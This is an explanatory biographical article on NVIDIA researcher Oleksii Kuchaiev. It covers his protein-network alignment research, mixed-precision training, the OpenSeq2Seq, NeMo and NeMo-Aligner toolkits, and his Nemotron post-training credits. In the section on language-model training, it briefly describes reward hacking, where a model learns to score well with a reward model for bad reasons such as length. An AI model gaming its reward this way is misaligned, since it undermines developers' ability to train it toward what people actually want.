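# Oleksii Kuchaiev: from biological network alignment to NVIDIA's NeMo and the post-training of language models

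## Career, roles and main collaborators

Oleksii Kuchaiev is a computer scientist at the chip company NVIDIA, where he works on training language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Irvine, in 2010 with research on the protein networks of different species, and held applied research jobs at Microsoft and Apple before joining NVIDIA. There he helped build NeMo, an open-source toolkit for speech and language models, and became one of the leaders of post-training for Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of openly released language models. Post-training is all the training a model goes through after it has learned to predict text.

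### Irvine

The doctorate has the firmest date in Oleksii Kuchaiev's career. The Mathematics Genealogy Project, a database of dissertations and their supervisors, dates it to 2010 and lists its title as *Modeling and Alignment of Biological Networks* and Nataša Pržulj as the only adviser. In a biological network of this kind, each node is a protein in a cell, and a line joins two proteins that bind to each other. Modelling such a network means finding a simple rule that generates networks of the same shape, while aligning two networks means matching the nodes of one to those of the other.

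The papers from those years cover both halves of the title. Academic Tree, another database of academic lineages, lists nine entries from 2009 to 2011 on its page *Oleksii Kuchaiev, Ph.D*. Three are about the structure of protein networks, how they evolve and how to correct errors in the data. Four are about alignment, though two of those are the preprint and journal version of the same study. Another applies network analysis to the brain. The last is for GraphCrunch 2, a software tool for modelling, alignment and clustering, so Kuchaiev was turning research methods into software for other people well before NeMo.

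Tijana Milenković is second author of the 2010 study that introduced GRAAL, a method for aligning protein networks. Wayne Hayes co-authored that study and worked on GraphCrunch 2 and the paper about how protein networks evolve.

Author order gives some idea of who did what. In biology and much of computer science, the first name usually belongs to the person who did most of the work and the last to the senior researcher who supervised it, often the head of the group. This is only a custom, and plenty of papers break it. It fits the Irvine papers well: Kuchaiev is first on eight of the nine entries and Pržulj is last on eight, as one would expect of a doctoral student and an adviser. (The odd one out has Pržulj first and Hayes last.)

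Kuchaiev, a first author in 2010, is listed last on the 2024 papers that introduced NeMo-Aligner, NVIDIA's post-training software, and HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings. This suggests that he supervised the work. At a company, however, the last author may simply be the team's manager, and the order alone does not show how many of the ideas were his.

### Microsoft, Apple and NVIDIA

After Irvine, Kuchaiev worked in applied research at Apple and Microsoft before joining NVIDIA, according to *Oleksii Kuchaiev*, a four-sentence biography on NVIDIA's developer site. The biography gives no years for either job or for his move to NVIDIA. It lists Apple first, but that doesn't show he worked there first. The Academic Tree list of his publications stops in 2011, but this doesn't reliably date a change of job, because papers often appear long after the work and companies leave much of their research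 unpublished.

The biography gives his job title as senior applied scientist in the AI Applications group and his research focus as deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) for speech recognition and natural language processing. The page is undated, but it lists three of his posts for the company's blog. One is about OpenSeq2Seq, an earlier toolkit, and two are about NeMo. The newest covers NeMo 1.0, so the job title probably dates from that period and is a poor guide to his position in late 2026.

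Kuchaiev and Boris Ginsburg wrote early deep learning papers together at NVIDIA and then collaborated on NeMo. In 2025, both were listed among the leaders of the Nemotron models.

Kuchaiev's profile on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, lists his interest as "deep learning for conversational ai", and NVIDIA's blog described NeMo as a conversational AI toolkit. In the NeMo 1.0 period, conversational AI typically meant a chain of separate networks, one to turn speech into text, another to interpret the text, and a third to turn the reply into speech. Language models have since replaced much of that chain. The only article on Kuchaiev's profile announces a post-training dataset of six million multilingual reasoning examples.

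### The basic terms of language-model training

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. *Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of its training. The training software goes through an enormous body of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the token at position t. The pretrained model can continue a text convincingly, but it may well follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text.

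*Post-training* turns that text predictor into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools). It often begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to example requests. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that normally only the answer's tokens count. Imitation is limited because the examples have to come from a person or another model that can already do the task.

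*Reinforcement learning* (RL) can go past that limit because the model learns from its own attempts. It writes several answers to a request, each answer gets a score, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The aim is to raise the average score of the model's answers, often with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

The result then depends on where the score comes from. For a maths problem with a known solution, a program can compare the final answers. A program can't check a letter of condolence this way, so developers use a *reward model*, a second model trained on human judgements of answers to produce scores itself. It can score far more answers than people can, because human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. But it only approximates those judgements, so a model in training can learn to produce answers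 that score well for bad reasons, such as length. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

The word "alignment" in Kuchaiev's dissertation title comes back in his NVIDIA work with an unrelated meaning.

*Network alignment*, as the term was used at Irvine, is a matching problem, unrelated to aligning a language model with people's wishes. The task is to pair each node of the smaller of two networks with a different node of the larger one, so that as many connections as possible correspond. If two proteins interact in yeast, a good alignment will tend to match them to two human proteins that also interact.

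In NVIDIA's papers, *model alignment* means training a language model to follow instructions and to answer in ways that people prefer. The company's report *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), for example, describes building a family of reasoning models in five stages. Supervised fine-tuning and a large round of reinforcement learning on mathematics and science are followed by "a short alignment phase focused on instruction following and human preference".

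Researchers who worry about advanced AI use "AI alignment" for a much larger question, whether a very capable system would have goals that are safe for people. A model can score very well after NVIDIA's alignment phase without anyone knowing whether its goals are safe in that sense. The word "alignment" appears in both Kuchaiev's protein research and his chatbot work by coincidence, not because he pursued one interest throughout his career.

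### Leadership in the Nemotron credits

NVIDIA publishes its large model reports under the company's name and thanks individuals at the end, often grouped by what they worked on. These lists are the most direct evidence of Kuchaiev's role.

*Llama-Nemotron*, from May 2025, covers three models of 8, 49 and 253 billion parameters and lists its contributors in eight groups. Seven of the ten people in the Leadership group, including Kuchaiev and Ginsburg, are marked as core contributors. The 17 people listed under Post-training include Tugrul Konuk, who is also in the Leadership group, but not Kuchaiev. The report alone doesn't show which part of the work Kuchaiev led.

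The white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (December 2025) groups its credits under 19 headings, from pretraining data to marketing. Kuchaiev appears under two: Posttraining, which has more than seventy names, and Leadership, which has 22. Only one other person, Jian Zhang, appears under both. Kuchaiev's presence in both groups is the strongest reason to call him one of the leaders of post-training at NVIDIA, but this is an inference, and neither list gives his job title.

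It also leaves his rank unclear. The names are in roughly alphabetical order by first name, so their position doesn't indicate seniority, unlike the last place on a research paper. The 22 people in the Leadership group are also different kinds of leader. Kari Briski is a vice president for generative AI software, according to Martindale (2026), in *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super*. Mostofa Patwary and Ran El-Yaniv have second credits for pretraining and for compression (making a finished model smaller), and presumably lead technical work in those areas.

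For Nemotron 3 Super, the middle-sized model of that generation, NVIDIA thanked several hundred people in a single alphabetical list instead of in groups. The list includes Kuchaiev, which is good evidence that he took part but doesn't show what he did.

NVIDIA has since added newer models to the product line. *nemotron 3.5 lightning* is NVIDIA's catalogue page for a model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion at a time, and Martindale reported the launch of Nemotron 4 Super on 3 December 2026. The leadership credits from 2025 may not apply to these models, since the company's organisation could have changed within a year.

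### The post-training collaborators

Kuchaiev's most frequent co-authors on post-training are a much smaller group than the people credited on Nemotron. Zhilin Wang is the lead author and Yi Dong a co-author of the first HelpSteer papers, which present open datasets of human ratings and comparisons of model answers. Gerald Shen is the lead author of the paper on the NeMo-Aligner software. Olivier Delalleau and Jiaqi Zeng worked on both the software and the datasets. Zeng is a senior applied research scientist who, according to NVIDIA's *Jiaqi Zeng*, works mainly on model alignment, reasoning and parameter-efficient training (adapting a model by changing only a small part of it).

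Most of these collaborators also worked on the large models. *Llama-Nemotron* lists Zeng and Shen as core contributors to post-training, with Delalleau and Wang in the same group. It also credits Zeng and Wang for data, but does not credit Dong. The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* white paper credits Shen for post-training software, Delalleau for post-training, and Zeng for both.

A computer-science bibliography lists at least 41 papers by Oleksii Kuchaiev from 2009 to 2025, and the 2025 titles are mostly about feedback and scoring. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* appeared in April and *HelpSteer3-Preference* in May. *RLBFF*, published in September, is an attempt to combine human feedback with rewards that a program can verify. A paper on a reward model that reasons before it scores followed in October.

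A small team's work on "dedicated feedback and edit models", the subject of another 2025 paper on the page, produced a system in which one model identifies problems in a draft answer, a second makes the edits, and a third picks the best edited version. The *Llama-Nemotron* team ran 20,000 prompts through this system and added the resulting answers to their large model's training data.

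## Doctoral research: matching the protein networks of two species

Proteins carry out many of a cell's functions, mostly by binding to one another. Laboratories map these networks of interactions by testing many proteins for binding at once. The yeast network in Kuchaiev's doctoral papers has 2,390 proteins and 16,127 interactions, or edges, and the human one has 9,141 proteins and 41,456 interactions.

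Biologists know what many proteins do in yeast, flies or worms, and would like to apply that knowledge to humans. They usually compare sequences, the order of the building blocks in each protein, because similar sequences suggest a common ancestor and often a similar job. But sequence comparison misses some matches. Ageing, for example, is hard to study directly in people because they live so long, yet sequence comparison finds no human counterpart for about 20% of the ageing-related genes in laboratory species, according to *The post-genomic era of biological network alignment* (Faisal, Meng and colleagues, 2015). Two proteins that sit in similar places in their networks may do similar work even if their sequences look unrelated.

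Kuchaiev worked on global alignment, the one-to-one matching of whole networks. Some other methods search for small matching regions and may match one protein to several. The usual score for a global alignment is *edge correctness*, the percentage of the smaller network's interactions that the alignment maps to interactions in the larger one.

These yeast and human networks have too many possible alignments to check them all; the number has more than 9,000 digits. No one knows an efficient method that finds the best alignment in every case, because the task includes the subgraph isomorphism problem (deciding whether one network contains an exact copy of another), which is NP-complete. The data are also noisy, with missing interactions and false ones. Practical methods therefore aim for a good alignment and can't guarantee the best.

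### How GRAAL works

In *Topological network alignment uncovers biological function and phylogeny* (2010), Kuchaiev, Milenković and colleagues introduced GRAAL, short for "graph aligner". Kuchaiev and Milenković are listed as equal contributors. GRAAL uses only topology, the pattern of connections, so it can align road maps or social networks as well as protein networks.

Kuchaiev and colleagues left sequences out because, they argued, networks hold different information. Proteins with identical sequences can fold differently in different surroundings, and end up with different functions and partners. The preprint, which they first posted in 2008, adds that entirely different sequences can produce the same structure. The team expected that combining both kinds of data would eventually work best, but first wanted to see how much biology they could learn from the network alone.

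GRAAL starts by describing each protein's surroundings in the network. A *graphlet* is a small connected piece of a network, and there are 30 possible shapes with two to five nodes. Interchangeable positions within a shape count as one, so a path of three nodes has two distinct positions, the end and the middle. The 30 shapes have 73 distinct positions in total. GRAAL counts how often a node occupies each of them, and the 73 counts form the node's *signature*. The first count is the node's degree, its number of neighbours. Milenković and Pržulj had already published the signature and the method of comparing signatures in 2008.

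To compare node u in one network with node v in the other, GRAAL computes a distance for each position i:

Dᵢ(u, v) = wᵢ × |log(uᵢ + 1) − log(vᵢ + 1)| / log(max(uᵢ, vᵢ) + 2)

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the two counts and wᵢ is a weight. If the counts are 3 and 8 and the weight is 1, the distance is |ln 4 − ln 9| / ln 10, or about 0.35. Counts of 103 and 108 also differ by five, but their distance is only about 0.01, because the logarithms make proportional differences matter more than absolute ones. The weights correct for overlap. A node in many triangles will also appear in many larger shapes that contain triangles, so the triangle position gets a higher weight than positions in those larger shapes. The sum of the 73 distances divided by the sum of the weights is D, which lies between 0 and 1, and the signature similarity is S = 1 − D.

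The next step turns similarity into a cost for pairing the two nodes:

C(u, v) = 2 − [(1 − α) × (deg u + deg v) / (max deg G + max deg H) + α × S(u, v)]

G and H are the two networks, and "max deg" is the highest degree in each. The parameter α sets how much the signatures count against the degrees. Well-connected nodes are cheaper to pair, so GRAAL aligns the densest parts first, where a similar signature is harder to get by accident. (The paper describes a cost of 0 as a perfect match, but the printed formula can't go below 1. This doesn't affect the alignment, which depends only on the order of the costs.)

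GRAAL then takes the pair with the lowest cost as its seed, breaking ties at random. It collects the nodes exactly one step from each seed node and pairs them, starting with the lowest-cost pair. It does the same for the nodes two steps away, then three, and so on. The paper calls these sets of nodes spheres.

Some nodes usually remain unmatched, so GRAAL repeats the procedure on versions of the networks in which an edge joins any two nodes up to two steps apart, and then up to three. This lets a chain of two or three interactions in one species match a single interaction in the other, which allows for proteins that one lineage gained or lost. The program stops when every node in the smaller network has a partner.

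### Yeast against human

GRAAL's best yeast-human alignment, at α = 0.8, matched 1,890 of the 16,127 yeast interactions, an edge correctness of 11.72%. Its main competitor was IsoRank, which pairs two proteins when their neighbours also pair well. Singh, Xu and Berger described the method in *Pairwise Global Alignment of Protein Interaction Networks By Matching Neighborhood Topology*. IsoRank can also use sequences, but on topology alone it matched 628 interactions, or 3.89%. The largest connected shared subnetwork had 900 interactions among 267 proteins in GRAAL's alignment, compared with 261 among 116 in IsoRank's. GRAAL breaks ties randomly, so its alignments vary from run to run, and about 60% of the pairs stayed the same across up to 40 runs.

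Kuchaiev and colleagues tested the score in two ways. First, they compared it with a random alignment of the same networks, in which each yeast interaction falls on a random pair of human proteins. Only about 0.1% of human protein pairs interact, so about 16 interactions would match by chance, and they put the probability of 1,890 or more matches below 7 × 10⁻⁸. This is a weak test, since almost any method designed to match edges should beat random placement.

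For the second, much tougher comparison, the team ran GRAAL on pairs of random networks with as many nodes and edges as the real ones. In the best-fitting model, nodes are points in space and an edge joins any two that are close enough. Pairs from this model have no common ancestry, yet they reached an average edge correctness of 8.8%. The real score is still significantly higher (p < 8.4 × 10⁻³), but about three quarters of it could come from the general shape that protein networks have in common. The other random models scored between 0.31% and 5.89%, and the team deliberately reported the p-value for the least favourable model.

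The biological evidence was mixed. In one matched region of 52 proteins, 98% of the yeast proteins and 67% of the human ones take part in splicing, the editing of RNA before a cell makes a protein from it. That would be unlikely to happen by chance. Across the whole alignment, 45.1% of pairs shared at least one term in the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of protein functions. This was only slightly more than IsoRank's 44.2%, even though the alignment matched three times as many interactions.

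The team also aligned the metabolic networks of seven protists (mostly single-celled organisms such as the malaria parasite) and used edge correctness to build a family tree. This tree closely resembled the one from genetic sequences, while trees from IsoRank's alignments were no better than random. But the metabolic networks came partly from sequence comparisons, so the agreement isn't fully independent evidence. *Reconstruction of phyletic trees by global alignment of multiple metabolic networks* objects that GRAAL ignores sequence features that may matter for ancestry.

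GRAAL reached other biologists through a program described in *GraphCrunch 2* (Kuchaiev, Stevanović and colleagues, 2011). Its graphical interface offered GRAAL, seven random-network models and a tool for clustering similar nodes. Kuchaiev and colleagues left out H-GRAAL, a related method that produced alignments of similar quality but ran much more slowly. They also warned users not to run GRAAL on noisy biological networks, which included much of the protein data then available. In *Wnt signal transduction pathways*, an unrelated group later used the program to compare a cell-signalling pathway across species.

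### MI-GRAAL

The MI-GRAAL paper is the best evidence of Kuchaiev's own contribution to network alignment, because it has only two authors. In *Integrative network alignment reveals large regions of global network similarity*, Kuchaiev and Pržulj (2011) aimed to combine several kinds of evidence and make the alignments more stable.

The program can use five measures. Four describe the network: signature, degree, how densely a node's neighbours connect to each other, and the distance to the farthest node. The fifth is sequence similarity. For a yeast protein and a possible human partner, the program calculates the fraction of human proteins that would be a strictly worse match on each measure. It adds these fractions to get a confidence score, so the user doesn't have to set a balance such as α.

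MI-GRAAL also changed the outward search. It considers a pair of proteins only if they already have neighbours matched to each other, so each new pair adds at least one matched interaction. It then finds the set of pairs in the neighbourhood with the highest total confidence, whereas GRAAL picks the best-scoring pairs one at a time.

Edge correctness doubled to 23.26% in the best yeast-human run, which used signatures alone. The average over 30 signature-only runs was 19.73%. Combining signatures with degrees, neighbour density and sequences gave an edge correctness of 18.68%, and the alignments were 99.95% identical between runs.

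The paper's main finding was that 77.7% of yeast proteins belong to a connected subnetwork that also exists in the human network. However, this subnetwork of 1,858 proteins has only 3,467 interactions, 21.5% of yeast's total, so most of the interactions among those proteins have no match in the human alignment.

Kuchaiev and Pržulj also rebuilt the family tree of five herpesviruses from network alignments alone, and it matched the accepted tree except for the position of the common ancestor. But there are only 15 possible trees of this kind for five species, so a random guess would be right one time in 15.

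### Why a high score can mislead

The yeast-human results from the two papers show how loosely matched interactions and shared function are connected:

| Method | Edge correctness | Interactions in largest shared subnetwork | Pairs with a shared function term |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoRank, topology only | 3.89% | 261 | 44.2% |
| GRAAL | 11.72% | 900 | 45.1% |
| MI-GRAAL, signatures only | 23.26% | 3,467 | 46.67% |
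| MI-GRAAL, most stable version | 18.68% | 2,490 | 47.84% |
| MI-GRAAL, sequence votes only | 13.73% | 1,837 | 50.58% |

Edge correctness rose sixfold from the first row to the third, while shared function rose by only about two and a half percentage points, though the two papers may have counted function terms slightly differently. Part of the advantage for sequences is circular, because biologists assigned many of the function terms by comparing sequences. When Kuchaiev and Pržulj kept only terms with experimental support, the gap narrowed, with 12.4% for the signature version and 14.43% for the sequence version.

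Their bacterial results are less favorable to topology. For both pairs of species they aligned, the alignment with the highest edge correctness did not have a significant share of protein pairs with common functions. Adding sequence data lowered edge correctness by about two points in each case but made that share significant.

In *Corbi*, Huang, Wu and Zhang (2013) then compared MI-GRAAL with four other methods on yeast and human. It had the highest edge correctness, 20.52%, but fewer than 55% of its pairs shared a function term, compared with more than 80% for each of the others. They also made altered copies of the yeast network by duplicating some proteins and deleting some interactions, so that they knew the right partner for every protein. MI-GRAAL matched 38% of the interactions but only 7.78% of the proteins correctly.

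Huang and colleagues were promoting their own aligner, which matched 97.57% of the proteins correctly. Their test favored methods that use sequences, because the copied proteins kept their original sequences, and even a plain sequence search scored 89.40%. MI-GRAAL used the same sequences as one of its five measures but still failed to match most of the proteins correctly, presumably because its four network measures outweighed the accurate sequence measure.

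Edge correctness can't detect this kind of error because it counts every matched interaction as a success, whichever proteins are involved. A program can also raise the score by placing a sparse region on a dense one, where almost any arrangement matches some interactions. A fairer score, S³, divides the matched interactions by all the interactions among the aligned proteins in either network, so unmatched interactions in the dense region lower the score. *Node correctness*, the share of proteins matched to the right partner, is better still, but researchers can calculate it only when they know the correct matching.

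Crawford, Sun and Milenković (2015), in *Fair evaluation of global network aligners*, used both measures, among others, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They swapped the parts of MI-GRAAL and a newer program, GHOST, and found that MI-GRAAL scored nodes better, while the best search strategy depended on the data. The amount of sequence information made little difference, but leaving out topology gave poor alignments. Milenković had helped to create GRAAL, so this wasn't a fully independent test. It also used different networks from the Corbi study, and the disagreement over sequences is hard to settle from these two papers.

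### Later aligners and Hayes's work up to 2026

Newer programs soon became more accurate than the GRAAL family. *MAGNA* (2013) improved on IsoRank, MI-GRAAL and GHOST by optimising the whole alignment directly. In *Discovering large conserved functional components in global network alignment by graph matching*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2018) reported larger alignments and denser shared subnetworks using both topology and sequences. They still considered it difficult to produce an alignment that was good by both structural and biological standards. More recently, *Supervised biological network alignment with graph neural networks* applied machine learning to alignment and evaluated the resulting pairs by how much their known functions overlap.

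Newer methods outscored GRAAL, but according to *An interdisciplinary survey of network similarity methods* (2019), most later global aligners use some variation on its strategy of starting from a seed and extending through the neighbourhood.

Wayne Hayes, one of GRAAL's co-authors, kept working on alignment by topology alone. He attributes the weak results to missing data. More than 90% of interaction experiments are on human proteins, so networks for other species may lack most of their edges. His program SANA makes 100 good but different alignments of the same networks and treats pairs that recur across them as more reliable. To test it, he and two colleagues used data from 2010 to predict the functions of human proteins from those of rat proteins, and checked the predictions against what biologists knew in 2020. Hayes said in *Cutting-Edge Work in Topological Network Alignment by Wayne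 Hayes and Students*, a 2022 UCI news article, that the predictions were about as accurate as those of any other method, but the article gives no accuracy figures.

This is a stronger test than GRAAL had in 2010, when Kuchaiev and colleagues checked their predictions with a text-mining tool that looked for articles mentioning a protein in connection with its predicted function. The tool found support for 42% of the predicted molecular functions in yeast, but only 3% of the predicted biological processes. Hayes now says that nobody before SANA had successfully predicted function across species from network edges alone, which implies that the GRAAL paper's predictions were unsuccessful.

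He repeated the point in June 2026, writing with two coauthors that alignment by topology alone "produced little of value for its first decade" (Wang, Ye and Hayes, *Topology-only Local Network Alignment, Part 1. Seeds*, 2026). Their new program, BLANT, looks for small regions with nearly identical wiring instead of aligning whole networks. It uses graphlets of 6 to 15 nodes because the smaller ones that GRAAL counted, with up to five nodes, all have at least two interchangeable positions and so can't determine a unique match. BLANT found near-perfect matches of up to 150 protein pairs, and up to half of those pairs differed from the ones a global alignment would give.

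## Software for training neural networks: OpenSeq2Seq, NeMo and NeMo-Aligner

Kuchaiev wrote two of his early NVIDIA papers with Ginsburg as his only co-author. In *Factorization tricks for LSTM networks*, Kuchaiev and Ginsburg (2017) made a language model smaller. An LSTM is a network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory, and most of its computation is multiplication by very large matrices. They replaced each matrix of 67 million numbers with the product of two smaller ones with 18 million in total. After a week of training on four GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), the smaller network had a perplexity of 36.3, compared with 35.1 for the original. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so the smaller network did slightly worse, with about a third as many parameters in its LSTM layers.

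*Training Deep AutoEncoders for Collaborative Filtering* (2017), by the same two authors, presents a network that predicts how people will rate films. It compresses a person's known ratings into a short code, then expands the code into predicted ratings for all 17,768 films. During training, they also fed the predictions back in as a new example, because a perfect set of predictions should come out unchanged. Trained on earlier Netflix ratings and tested on later ones, the network had an error of 0.9099 on a five-point scale, versus 0.9224 for the best earlier model in the paper's comparison.

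### Training with 16-bit numbers

Another 2017 paper, *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), had a more lasting effect. It showed how to do most of the arithmetic in 16 bits instead of the usual 32 without losing accuracy. Kuchaiev was one of its eleven authors from Baidu and NVIDIA. The paper credits Sharan Narang and Paulius Micikevicius equally as the main contributors, and Kuchaiev appears in an alphabetical list that follows Micikevicius's name.

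Numbers with 16 bits take half the memory of 32-bit numbers, and NVIDIA's Volta chips, new at the time, could multiply them much faster. But the standard 16-bit format has a narrow range. Its largest number is 65,504, and its smallest positive number is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006.

Training involves many numbers smaller than that. For each weight, or parameter, the software computes a *gradient*, which measures how much the model's error, or *loss*, would change if the weight changed slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient of 2⁻²⁶ rounds to zero in 16 bits, so the weight wouldn't move.

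*Loss scaling* fixes this by multiplying the loss by a constant, say 1,024, before computing the gradients, so every gradient grows by the same factor. The gradient of 2⁻²⁶ becomes 2⁻¹⁶, which 16 bits can hold. Dividing by 1,024 before the update restores the true value.

The format is also coarse. Just above 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart. If a weight is 1 and the update is 0.0001, the sum rounds back to 1, and ten thousand such updates would leave the weight at 1 when it should have reached 2. The software therefore keeps a *master copy* of the weights in 32 bits, where small updates can add up. One training step goes like this:

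1. Round the master weights to a 16-bit copy.
2. Run the network on some examples with the 16-bit copy and compute the loss.
3. Multiply the loss by the scaling factor and compute the gradients in 16 bits.
4. Convert the gradients to 32 bits, divide by the factor and update the master weights.

If the factor is too large, some gradients exceed 65,504 and become infinite. The software can detect this, skip the update and try a smaller factor. Some networks also need 32-bit precision to add up long lists of products of 16-bit numbers.

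Narang and colleagues tested what happens without these safeguards. Leaving out the master copy cut a Mandarin speech recogniser's accuracy by 80% in relative terms. An object detector failed to train without loss scaling, but with a scaling factor of only 8 it scored 77.1%, against 76.9% in full 32-bit training. Several image classifiers needed no scaling. Without it, training of one language model diverged after 300,000 steps. That model had the same LSTM design as Kuchaiev and Ginsburg's baseline, so they may have contributed the experiment, but the paper doesn't list individual contributions.

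Loss scaling has since become unnecessary for many models. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the newer 16-bit format, bfloat16, avoids it by covering the same range as 32-bit numbers. However, bfloat16 is even less precise than the older 16-bit format, so small updates still get lost. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes 32-bit master weights as essential for reinforcement learning.

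### OpenSeq2Seq

Kuchaiev's own contribution is clearer in OpenSeq2Seq, a free toolkit that made mixed precision easy to use. He is first author of the paper on it, *Mixed-Precision Training for NLP and Speech Recognition with OpenSeq2Seq* (Kuchaiev, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2018). The toolkit is for models that turn one sequence into another, such as speech into text or English into German. It reduced mixed precision to one setting in a configuration file. The same file names the model's parts: a data layer that loads examples, an encoder that processes the input, a decoder that produces the output, and a loss.

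When a user turns on mixed precision, the toolkit wraps the ordinary training code and handles the conversions between 16 and 32 bits. It also uses the 32-bit master copy of the weights to calculate weight decay, a common method that pulls weights slightly towards zero. The pull is a small weight times a very small constant, and the result can round to zero in 16 bits.

According to the paper's abstract, training reaches the same accuracy 1.5 to 3 times faster. The detailed results vary more widely, with speedups of 1.5 to 2.7 times for translation, 1.6 times for speech synthesis and 3.6 times for speech recognition. Memory use for translation and speech recognition fell to 55–57% of the 32-bit figure.

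NVIDIA had a commercial reason to give this software away. In their March 2019 talk *OpenSeq2Seq*, Kuchaiev and Ginsburg (2019) listed an NVIDIA Volta or Turing GPU as part of the mixed-precision recipe, so the speed-up also gave users a reason to buy the company's newer chips. The method is public and other chip makers can support it, but NVIDIA tuned and tested the toolkit on its own hardware.

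### NeMo and the problem of mismatched parts

OpenSeq2Seq lasted only a few years. Its code last changed in May 2021 and the project is now archived, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. By then NVIDIA had NeMo, short for "neural modules", which Kuchaiev, Li and colleagues built to be more flexible (*NeMo*, 2019). Kuchaiev is the first of the paper's 14 authors, so he probably led the early work on the software.

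Many older toolkits expected every model to have an encoder, a decoder and a loss. NeMo lets users connect any set of modules, and each module declares the *type* of its inputs and outputs, meaning what the numbers represent and their order. NVIDIA (2019) presented this as a difference from OpenSeq2Seq, which left type checking to the user.

In the paper's example of a speech recogniser, a data layer supplies recordings with their transcripts. An encoder turns each recording into a series of features, a decoder turns the features into letter probabilities for each moment, and a loss module compares the result with the transcript. The transcript doesn't mark when each letter was spoken, so the loss, called CTC, adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the letters with the audio.

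Suppose that two developers wrote the encoder and decoder separately. The encoder outputs a three-dimensional block of numbers arranged by time, then recording, then feature, but the decoder expects recording, then time, then feature. Ordinary software may accept the block and run without an error, because it checks only the sizes of the dimensions. The model then mixes up moments from different recordings and never learns, and the developers have to work out why. NeMo compares the encoder's output type with the decoder's input type when the user connects the modules, reports that two dimensions are swapped, and stops before training begins.

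The type checks depend on the types developers declare, and a developer can give an input a generic type that accepts anything. The checks also can't detect incorrect transcripts. Kuchaiev and colleagues called NeMo "framework-agnostic", meaning that it could run on different deep learning software, though the 2019 version supported only PyTorch.

NeMo's other aim was to make components reusable. In the paper's example, a user tries a different kind of speech recogniser by keeping the data layer and encoder, replacing the decoder and loss, and adding a small connector to make the shapes fit. Outside companies took an early interest. Kuchaiev presented NeMo at an NVIDIA conference in 2019, in a session with Georg Kucsko of Kensho Technologies on transcribing financial speech, according to the listing for *Speech Recognition and More Through Reusable Neural Components* (2019).

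The encoder in the example comes from Jasper, a speech model with 333 million parameters that Li, Lavrukhin and colleagues (2019) trained with OpenSeq2Seq. Kuchaiev was the fifth of the paper's eight authors. Without a separate language model, Jasper got 3.86% of the words wrong on the clean test recordings of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. Later that year, Kriman, Kuchaiev and colleagues (2019) reached an error rate of 3.90% with QuartzNet, which has only 19 million parameters, and released the model through NeMo.

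QuartzNet is so small because it splits Jasper's main operation into two steps. A Jasper-style layer combines all its input channels across a window of time at once, which takes K × c × c weights for a window of K steps and c channels. QuartzNet first processes each channel separately over time and then mixes the channels at each time step, which takes K × c + c × c weights. For a window of 33 steps and 256 channels, this cuts the layer from about 2.2 million weights to 74,000.

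### From speech to large language models

NeMo always had some language tools, and the 2019 version could train translation models and BERT, an early language model for tasks such as classifying sentences. But speech was still prominent in Kuchaiev's NVIDIA blog post *Accelerating Conversational AI Research with New Cutting-Edge Neural Networks and Features*, which announced speech models more accurate than Jasper and QuartzNet. The NeMo release it described also connected NeMo to Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training language models too large for one GPU.

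Megatron splits the matrices within each layer among several GPUs (*tensor parallelism*) and assigns different layers to different GPUs (*pipeline parallelism*). Users can combine both with *data parallelism*, in which several copies of the model process different examples. NVIDIA later advertised training for models of up to a trillion parameters. NeMo announced support for reinforcement learning from human feedback in December 2023, according to its news section as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *NVIDIA NeMo*. By 2025 the project called itself a "generative AI framework" and listed large language models first and speech last among its uses, according to Ecosyste.ms.

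The 2019 paper presented NeMo as a way to connect modules. Later descriptions emphasise scale, and much of that scale came from Megatron, so Kuchaiev's first authorship of the 2019 paper doesn't mean he designed the later NeMo.

### NeMo-Aligner: four models in two jobs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is hard to run on large models because it needs four of them at once. The *actor*, the model being trained, writes answers to a batch of prompts. A reward model scores the answers. A *critic* predicts the scores, so that training can favour answers that score above the prediction. A frozen *reference* copy of the original model shows how far the actor has drifted. Each model can have tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

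*NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a free toolkit for post-training language models, built on NeMo and Megatron. Kuchaiev, the paper's last author, probably supervised the work.

The toolkit runs the four models as two jobs on separate groups of GPUs. The actor and the reference differ only in their weights, so they share one group. The software keeps the reference's weights in ordinary computer memory and swaps them in when needed. The critic and the reward model share the other group in the same way. The two jobs exchange data without stopping to wait for each other, and users choose the group sizes so that both finish at about the same time. In the main test, the actor's job waited only 0.01 seconds per step for the critic's.

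Most of the time goes into generating answers. A model can process a whole training example at once, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time, and the GPU must fetch the weights from memory again for each token. Software designed for training does this badly, so NeMo-Aligner uses TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's program for running trained language models quickly, to generate the answers.

However, the actor's weights change at every step, unlike those of a finished model. Preparing the model for TensorRT-LLM from scratch each time would be slow, so the toolkit inserts the new weights into the version already in memory. Where memory allows, it also drops pipeline parallelism and uses only tensor parallelism before the actor generates text, which avoids slow communication between machines.

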